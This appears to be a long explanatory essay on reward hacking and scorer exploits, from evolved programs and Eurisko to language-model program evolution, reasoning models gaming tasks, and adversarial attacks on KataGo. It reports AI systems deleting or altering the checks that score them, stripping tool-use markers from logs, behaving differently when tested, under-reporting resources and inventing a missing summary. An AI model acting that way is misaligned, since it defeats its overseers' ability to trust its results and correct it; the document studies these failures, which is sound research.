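| Intended task | What scored well | What evolved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots that can travel | Movement across the ground | Robots of only a few cells, for which the simulator took longer time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground and the physics engine pushed them out, so they vibrated along | The team increased damping and the minimum size, and adjusted the time step |
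| Stopping an aircraft smoothly on a carrier | Low mechanical stress | Braking forces so large that the stored number overflowed to zero | The researcher, Robert Feldt, went on to propose evolution as a way of finding software faults |
| A new low-energy structure of carbon atoms | Low energy in a well-tested physical model | All the atoms at the same point in space | The physicists patched the model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |

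The best-known case involves Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy, a simple method dating from the 1970s, to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered versions of the current network, played one game with each, and ranked them by score. It then moved the network towards the best 50, giving the version in place $i$ a weight proportional to

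$$\log(50.5) - \log(i)$$

The winner gets about 8 percent of the total weight, whether it wins by one point or by a million. An exploit found by a single version therefore can't take over in one step, as it could if the program copied only the winner.

In one of the three five-hour runs on Q\*bert, the network learned to finish the first level and then hop around, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the game rapidly awarded points instead of moving on to the second level. The score reached nearly a million by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000, and add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

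The network was less reliable than its record score suggests. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games that differed only in how they began, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average was 263,242, about what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would give. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The team was comparing learning methods, so it didn't need to fix anything, and it listed the discovery of the bug among its contributions.

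Accounts of a second trick disagree. The agent jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life. In the first account, the software works and the flaw is in the scoring rule, so a repair would change the points for a kill, whereas the second account calls for a fix to the code.

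### Crashing the opponent

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that expressed its move as coordinates. Its output units used an exponential function, so the coordinates could be enormous. Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

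If a program stores every square, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically needs room for $10^{12}$ squares, or a terabyte at one byte each. A personal computer of the time typically had tens of megabytes of memory. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have been unaffected, and the network would have wasted its first move.

The intended task was to play five-in-a-row well. A forfeit counted as a win for the opponent. This rule is normal and hard to do without, because a losing program could otherwise escape defeat by crashing. The organisers could instead have limited how far away a move could be. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether anyone did.

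### Destroying the scorer's files

Another GenProg experiment scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was visibly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the text files when it ran. The test function gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so the other candidates got one too.

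This exploit gave the candidate no advantage over its rivals, because every candidate ended up with the same fitness. When fitness is equal, the covariance term in Price's equation is zero for every trait, and selection stops. Random change only had to produce the deletion once, whereas Sims's towers spread because they outscored the alternatives. The exploit worked because candidates could write to the files used to judge them and a failed comparison counted as a perfect match, so better test cases would not have prevented it.

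### Tests that candidates can pass without showing what they do

Some exploits depend on a pattern in the test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The team changed which objects were edible each generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some high-scoring networks nevertheless had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned it a reward. The team solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

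Randomising was not enough for Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. He worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and which ran faster if they performed certain computing tasks. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, separately from the benefits of faster replication. He therefore tried to block every mutation that increased the replication rate, using this procedure:

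1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
2. Measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment.
3. Eliminate the mutant if it replicates faster than its parent, and otherwise let it stay in the population.

Ofria's procedure eliminated mutants that replicated fast in a test environment. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated fast in the main population. They didn't need to understand that they were in a test, because the procedure left any fast replicator whose code happened to respond differently to the test's inputs.

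He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in normal life. This helped, but the rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the accelerating tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability $q$ passes a single test with probability $1-q$, so at $q = 0.5$ half of such mutants pass.

The test eliminates half of these mutants, but each is tested only once, when the mutation occurs. The survivors' offspring replicate faster in every later generation and aren't tested again until they mutate themselves. If the survivors leave 25 percent more offspring per generation than their rivals (an invented figure), they more than make up for the loss in four generations, since $1.25^4 \approx 2.4$. Repeating the test would help only partly. Ten tests in a row would catch nearly every mutant with $q = 0.5$, but one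 with $q = 0.05$ would pass all ten about 60 percent of the time.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer survive because of one lucky result at the moment of mutation.

### Eurisko's fleets

In the cases so far, the flaw was in the researchers' own set-up or in a rival program. Eurisko instead competed under rules that other people had written for human players. Its creator, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, entered it in the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that each tournament had six knockout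 rounds and that the program's fleets won both. An entrant with even odds in every match would win both tournaments about once in 4,096 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation.

Eurisko began with about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun, similar to what most people entered. It altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules that would have favoured the winner. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved, gave them less weight, and tried a very different fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports about 10,000 battles in total. Based on Lenat's figure of 1,300 hours of computing, each battle would have averaged about eight minutes, which fits his statement that battles took between two and 30 minutes.

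The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical match it lost more ships than it sank in each exchange, but it had enough ships to outlast its opponent. After one exchange it led by 81 ships to 15, after two by 70 to 11, and after four by 46 to 1.

The fleet also took advantage of quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet included a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs and came back to start again. When Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

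The organisers banned repairs, among other changes, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. But the new rules also had peculiarities, and Eurisko won again in 1982, this time with a very fast, unarmoured fleet. In his paper, Lenat anticipated a third tournament with further rule changes. A year later he told Johnson that Eurisko's run had ended because the organisers asked him to stay away, saying they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

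Lenat does not claim that Eurisko beat everyone unaided, though people sometimes tell the story that way. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The winning idea was not entirely out of other people's reach, since a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. Lenat also says that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and probably little that would apply to real naval design. Nearly all these details come from Lenat, because Johnson relied on Lenat's paper and an interview with him.

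Whether the fleets were exploits depends on whose goal we use to judge them. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleets won it. The organisers presumably wanted a contest between plausible warships, and by that standard the fleets won on technicalities.

Eurisko also produced an exploit that nobody could justify. It scored each of its rules of thumb, up to a maximum of about 1,000, partly on what the rule had helped to discover. One new rule reached nearly the maximum score. Lenat found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not change it. The file deletion in GenProg needed the same kind of fix.

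### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

When both sides keep learning, an agent's opponents sometimes counter an exploit before the developers do. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Only visibility affected the reward. The hiders gained a point at each moment when all of them were hidden and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The researchers wanted to see whether this competition would lead the agents to use tools.

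The hide-and-seek agents' strategies developed in six stages. After some simple chasing, the hiders built shelters from boxes, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to move the ramps away and lock them in place. In the fifth stage, the seekers exploited a quirk of the simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it was not touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb from a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box, and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. In the sixth stage, the hiders locked all the boxes before building.

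Baker's team left box surfing in the game and counted it as a stage of progress. Hiders could counter it by locking the boxes, which the game already allowed. Seekers had no counter when hiders occasionally learned to take a box as a shield and run out of the play area, far from anyone who might see them. To discourage this, OpenAI changed the reward to penalise agents that went too far outside. Other agents exploited errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. The team left preventing such behaviour to future research.

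A hider earned the same visibility reward behind a well-built wall as it did far outside the play area, so the researchers had to watch the games to tell the difference. Researchers also discovered Krcah's falling poles and GenProg's broken programs by watching. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly.

### How much the anecdotes can show

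For several of these cases, the only detailed account is an anecdote, sometimes about work done decades earlier. Lehman and colleagues gathered 90 submissions through mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes as what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They were also arguing that digital evolution is as creative and surprising as natural evolution. Two of their four categories contain legitimate solutions and parallels with biology, with no exploits.

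A collection like this is good evidence that exploits happen and of how they work. One case is enough to show that a mechanism is possible, and readers can check some mechanisms themselves. For example, an empty list passes a test that checks only whether a list is sorted. The details are less certain, as the two accounts of Q\*bert's lost life show.

The collection can't show how often exploits happen. That would require knowing how many experiments people ran, including the uneventful ones, and 90 is only the number of stories people sent in. Those stories could make exploits seem more common than they are, because people were asked for surprises, or less common, because many researchers fix an exploit and never mention it. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, which may well be true, but they also propose a survey to measure it.

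Chrabaszcz and colleagues provide a better basis for estimating how often exploits occur because they report all their main runs. They ran their method three times on each of eight games, for five hours per run, and one of the 24 runs has an average score that only the blinking-platform bug could explain. But that figure covers one bug and one training method, and it leaves out exploits that would not stand out in a table of scores.

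## Exploited scorers when language models write the candidates

In program evolution, a language model edits the candidate programs, whereas older evolutionary algorithms changed candidates at random. Kumar and colleagues evolved Core War programs this way, and other researchers use the method to look for faster algorithms and new mathematical constructions. A scorer still decides which programs survive, and it can have all the flaws of earlier scorers. The main change is that the language model producing new candidates can read text and code.

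### How a language model takes the place of mutation

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main parts of AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. The generator is a language model that rewrites some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator is ordinary code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each new program and scores it.

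OpenEvolve is a free program that works in much the same way. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, set out its loop:

1. Choose a parent program from an archive, favouring recent programs with high scores.
2. Write a prompt that contains the parent's code, three to five other programs from the archive, and instructions.
3. Ask a language model for an edit, and apply it to the parent.
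4. Check that the new program runs, score it on a small part of the benchmark, and go on to a larger part only if it does well enough.
5. Store it in the archive, a MAP-Elites grid, if it is the best program in its cell.

The grid has cells for the length of a program and for how much its code differs from that of others.

Georgiev's team mostly evolved programs that search for a solution within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored each program by the best object it found. One slow call to the language model can then start a search through millions of objects, with little compute spent on each. The search therefore has far more chances to exploit a flaw in the scorer than the number of programs suggests.

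A random mutation changes code without regard to what the code does. A language model can read the parent program, the instructions and often a description of the scorer, and then write an exploit. Suppose, as an illustration, that one random edit in 1,000 produces a working exploit, while a model given a description of the scorer produces one in every 20 edits. Over 100 edits, the chance of at least one exploit rises from about 10 percent to more than 99 percent.

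The prompts can also spread an exploit. In ordinary evolution, a trick passes from parents to offspring. Here, a high-scoring program also appears as an example when the model edits other programs, so the model can copy the trick into a program not descended from it.

An exploit in code written by a language model doesn't prove that the model understood the scorer. Some of the cases below could equally be mistakes that happened to score well.

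### Scorers that take the candidate's word

As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). With long prompts, this store, called the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which entries to discard to save memory. Poudel and colleagues looked for a policy that could discard most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. They scored each candidate by the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks.

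Two of four early runs, each with 500 rounds, produced policies that scored 95.6 when asked to discard 88 percent of the cache, close to the model's 95.7 with nothing discarded. The small difference looked suspicious, so the team inspected the individual tokens and found that both policies had kept every one. The original code moved the $k$ most important tokens to the end of a list and returned only those. The language model had deleted the five characters that cut the list down to the last $k$, so the function returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check its length.

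The exploit had given both policies the same score, but after the team restored the missing characters, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Published methods scored between 42.2 and 70.6 on the same test, so the first policy was fairly good and the second was worse than all of them.

Discarding information rarely makes a model more accurate, so a policy that keeps everything gets close to the highest possible score under that rule. A better search would only have found such a policy sooner. Nothing suggests that the model intended to cheat, and random mutation could easily have deleted the same five characters. The team was lucky to know the score without compression, because otherwise they might have mistaken 95.6 for a breakthrough.

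A similar gap appears in *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), first released in December 2025 and due at a conference in 2027. The paper studies ordinary caches, which keep copies of data for quick access. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote rules for choosing what to remove when a cache is full, and a simulator tested the rules on ten recorded workloads. Each rule needs a little memory of its own for every object in the cache, and it reports this amount to the simulator, which uses it to decide whether another object will fit.

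According to the paper's appendix, all fifty evolved rules under-reported their memory use, so they held more objects than the cache had room for. In the evaluator, they gained 3 to 5.1 percent over a simple rule that removes the oldest object first. The main text instead reports that several rules, including the best one, claimed 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. After the team fixed them by hand, the best rule gained between 1.2 and 13.66 percent. The corrected range goes higher than the uncorrected one, so the two presumably measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show how much of the original gain was false.

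A rough calculation suggests that the false part may have been small. If a rule claims 16 bytes per object but uses 40, a cache accepts

$$\frac{s + 40}{s + 16}$$

times as many objects of size $s$ as it should. For objects of 512 bytes, a common minimum for disk storage, that is 4.5 percent more objects. For objects of 4,096 bytes it is 0.6 percent.

If the appendix is right, selection doesn't explain why every rule under-reported. It could have favoured rules that under-reported by more, but there was no accurate rule to reject. The model must have made the error at the start, and later prompts could have passed it on because they included the best earlier rules. The fifty rules therefore aren't independent discoveries of the loophole.

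Dwivedula and colleagues also gave the same model a coding agent's tools, so that it could explore the simulator's code and run tests. None of the ten rules it produced this way repeated the error of under-reporting memory. But four of them changed internal data that they were only supposed to read, and one had a memory bug that the tests missed because they never ran that part of the code.

### Scorers that check only some cases

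Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding a genuine solution. One source of loopholes was answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Another was a "leaky verifier", which checks a condition only at separate points when the condition should hold everywhere.

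To see how such a leak works, suppose that a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the verifier checks only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x) = \cos(20\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them. It passes all eleven checks, although it is negative half the time. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. The verifier needs some other information, such as a limit on how quickly the function can change, before a finite number of checks can settle the matter.

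Another experiment used a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. If $n$ is a perfect square, the answer for an $n$ by $n$ grid is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, which gives 2,112 tiles here. The prompt called for a method that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but one program that did so gave uneven results on other sizes.

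Calling this an exploit would be harsh, since the original problem is about a perfect square and the team chose the tests. But anyone relying on the score would have thought the program did what the prompt asked. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, also warns that a perfect score can come from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

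Mathematicians do have one advantage, which is that they can often check the final object without trusting the program that found it. After using AlphaEvolve to improve a bound on the cost of multiplying matrices, the team behind *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) recalculated the result with exact fractions, to rule out rounding errors. (A later section covers automated checks for exploits.)

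### Candidates that can change the evidence

In a later run, Poudel and colleagues put markers around the formula for judging the importance of tokens, the only part of the program that the language model was meant to edit. The function that selected the top $k$ tokens was outside the markers. At round 1,073 of 1,500, the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the best policy the team found in the whole project. By round 1,264, another program scored 95.6. In that program, the model had rewritten the function outside the markers and removed the same five characters as before.

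OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, so it accepted edits anywhere in the file. Poudel's team writes in one place that the default prompt didn't mention the markers, and in another that the prompt included an instruction to edit the marked region, so it is unclear whether the model failed to follow an instruction. The team reported the program from round 1,073 as its result and rejected the later one, which it could do only because someone had looked at the code.

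The Darwin Gödel Machine gives candidates even more freedom, because each one is a coding agent that can modify its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the system keeps an archive of agents and grows a branching tree of new versions from them. One experiment reported in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a program for running tests.

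To detect agents that imitated a tool's output instead of using the tool, the researchers inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used one. Markers in the agent's own text indicated imitation. One agent's modification removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing and the agent got a high score without solving the problem. A GenProg candidate exploited the same weakness by deleting its answer files.

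The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Exploits were more frequent when the functions were left visible. This is more direct evidence than the cache cases provide that reading the scorer matters, because the same system behaved differently depending on whether the functions were visible. But hiding them was not enough to stop the agent that removed the markers.

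In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*. The system evolved CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and Sakana claimed they ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside programmers tested the kernels and found that some of the results were false. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Speed tests are especially vulnerable to this kind of failure because a program that skips the work runs faster.

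### Counting exploits in 600 runs

These cases show how exploits arise but not how common they are. Oved and colleagues provide a better basis for an estimate because they checked the winners of 600 logged runs. The runs used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs for each combination and 200 rounds per run. For comparison, the team had the same model write 8,000 programs per task independently, with no evolution.

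On a task to schedule 300 database transactions, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times the best score expected from independent sampling, but it had scheduled just three of the transactions. Counting only programs that scheduled all 300 reduced the ratio to 1.02.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
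| Sending data to many places cheaply | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data to many places cheaply | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to a language model | A program that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |

That makes at most 29 of the 593 runs checked, about 5 percent, most of them from one task. The scorers for the last two tasks checked whether the output was valid, and the team found no exploits there. Five tasks are too few to give a general rate, but the differences between them suggest that the scorer matters a great deal.

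Three runs in 120 may sound negligible. However, researchers usually report the best result of many runs, and an exploit with a very high score is almost certain to be the best. If each run has a 2.5 percent chance of producing one, the chance that it wins a set of 40 runs is

$$1 - 0.975^{40} \approx 64\%$$

Selection also spread the exploit within a run. In the run mentioned earlier, where all the top programs came to use it, more than a third of all candidates got the exploit's score.

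The rate also depends on the model. When Google's gemini-2.5-flash wrote the programs, none of the 118 winners the team checked on the scheduling task left out transactions, but three winners on the data-sending task misstated their prices.

### Models told to win

Program evolution can preserve an exploit that the language model wrote by accident. A model can also find an exploit while working on a single task, with no selection during the task. Its earlier training may have made this more likely.

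Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told language-model agents to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often exploited the set-up without further prompting. The ordinary language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Most people would assume that an instruction to win means winning by playing chess, even if this isn't stated.

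Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for exploits in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The scoring program, which was in the same folder, checked only that each summary existed and was 200 to 500 characters long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a model had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. In a third, a sales agent needed another $45,000 to meet its quota, but the only valid sale was worth about $30,000.

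Every leading model exploited at least some of the settings. Averaged over all eight settings, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest exploitation rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, and the models from OpenAI and Google were in between. These models date from 2025, so their successors may rank differently.

To measure the effect of reasoning training, the team compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model further to produce the second. Much of this added training was reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The second model had a higher exploit rate than the first in every pair.

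| Pair | Relative rise in exploit rate |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT and OLMo-3-32B-Think | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2; Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B | Between 56% and 170% |

A relative rise of 56 percent would increase a 20 percent rate to about 31 percent. The smallest rise came from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning. Across the pairs, exploits rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

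Part of the rise probably reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit. Some models had trouble with the more complicated settings before their reasoning training, and a model has to be able to get through a task to exploit it. The team couldn't tell whether the trained models had learned from exploits that earned reward during training or whether longer reasoning made them notice more opportunities. More room to reason raised the average exploit rate of all six models tested, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

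Some of the settings are debatable too. The sales agent's instructions make meeting the quota its top priority and only tell it to "avoid" discounts over 10 percent. A model that records a sale with a 21 percent discount may be following its instructions as it understands them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed some ambiguities, but they point out that most settings had at least one model with a low exploit rate, so it was possible to work out the right behaviour.

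EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers some evidence on the other side. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried many versions of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Its models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for some. The two findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and EleutherAI found that the Llama models were poor at finding exploits even when prompted. A model that rarely thinks of an exploit will rarely earn reward for one. (The next section discusses whether learned exploits lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.)

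Nishimura-Gasparian's team tried two changes to the prompt. The first gave the model a way out, such as ending the session if it couldn't solve the problem. This greatly reduced exploits by the OpenAI and xAI models but made no difference or slightly raised the rate in the others. It worked best in the setting with the missing article, where the exploit rate fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for the rest. The second change told the model not to use the particular exploit. This lowered the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost eliminated exploits in the sales setting but had a smaller effect in the coding settings with a wrong test. The team warns that the second method would probably work less well in practice, since developers seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid.

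In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

### What exploits do to a measurement

Exploits also make it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

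An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different figures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Suppose also that its chance of success on a task of length $t$ follows the curve

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

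| How to count the 30 cheated tasks | Success rate | Horizon if $\beta = 1$ | Horizon if $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 21 hours | 28 hours |
| As successes | 70% | 37 hours | 87 hours |

If success falls slowly as length increases, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. With the flatter curve, the highest estimate is about twelve times the lowest.

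There is no obviously right way to count tasks on which a model cheated. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have done some of them honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out is accurate only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it.

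## What a won contest leaves unmeasured

A candidate can win fairly, without exploiting a flaw in the scorer, and still disappoint its developers. Its record covers only the opponents it met, and others may play in ways it can't handle. The win condition depends on only some of the effects of its behaviour. Two candidates that behave identically throughout a contest get identical scores, even if they would behave very differently afterwards.

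### Opponents that training never produced

KataGo, the Go program whose reward grows with the size of the win, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. In a game, this attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, though it couldn't see the network's weights. The training worked like this:

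1. Start the attacker's network with random weights and play it against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the attacker searches for a move, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. (Ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the player does.)
3. Learn only from the attacker's turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search more deeply.

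The first attacker used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, a few stray enemy stones are enough to spoil a player's claim to a large area. KataGo passed with such stones still on the board, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. When the team stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

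The team then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo. The new attacker took about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and found a weakness in the play itself. It also beat the original, unrepaired version:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

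Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move, even on high-end home hardware.

The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 percent, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not reliably. The team took five board positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

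The attacker plays badly against people. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the attacker. This is an extreme case of overspecialisation to a rival, since the attacker only had to learn to beat KataGo.

People can copy the attack, but the evidence doesn't show that weak players can. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He could copy the attack because it is a plan, not a memorised sequence of moves. Carrying out the plan still takes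 some skill, because the player must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way. The attacker itself won only 6.1 percent of its games against one of those programs, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against another, ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage against both because it kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

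Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability. For a player $\pi$ it is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the score that an opponent $\pi'$ can expect against $\pi$, and $v$ is the score that perfect play would earn against perfect play. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players take turns with each colour, then $v = 0.5$ and exploitability can't exceed 0.5. At 4,096 positions per move, the attack shows that KataGo's is at least about 0.47. KataGo's results against itself can't reveal this, because they average 0.5 however exploitable it is.

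Ordinary selection would also have discarded the attacker, because a player that beats only KataGo wins about 5 percent of its games in a pool of 20 equally frequent opponents. AlphaStar's league avoided this problem by training some of its exploiters only against the main agents.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The attacker's win rate fell steadily. The attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even when that version examined only 32 positions per move.

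Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing again. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way. But the defence had made KataGo harder to attack, and the team thinks it plausible that much more defensive training of this kind would make an attack impractical.

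*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up by Tom Tseng and others, found that none of three defences withstood freshly trained attackers. The defences were KataGo's continuing defensive training, many alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 had received more than twice as much defensive training as the May version. Even so, one new attacker beat it in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The attacker repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, without using a ring, though this trick works less well when KataGo searches deeply. Most of the other reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, which suggests that KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training rather than rings in general.

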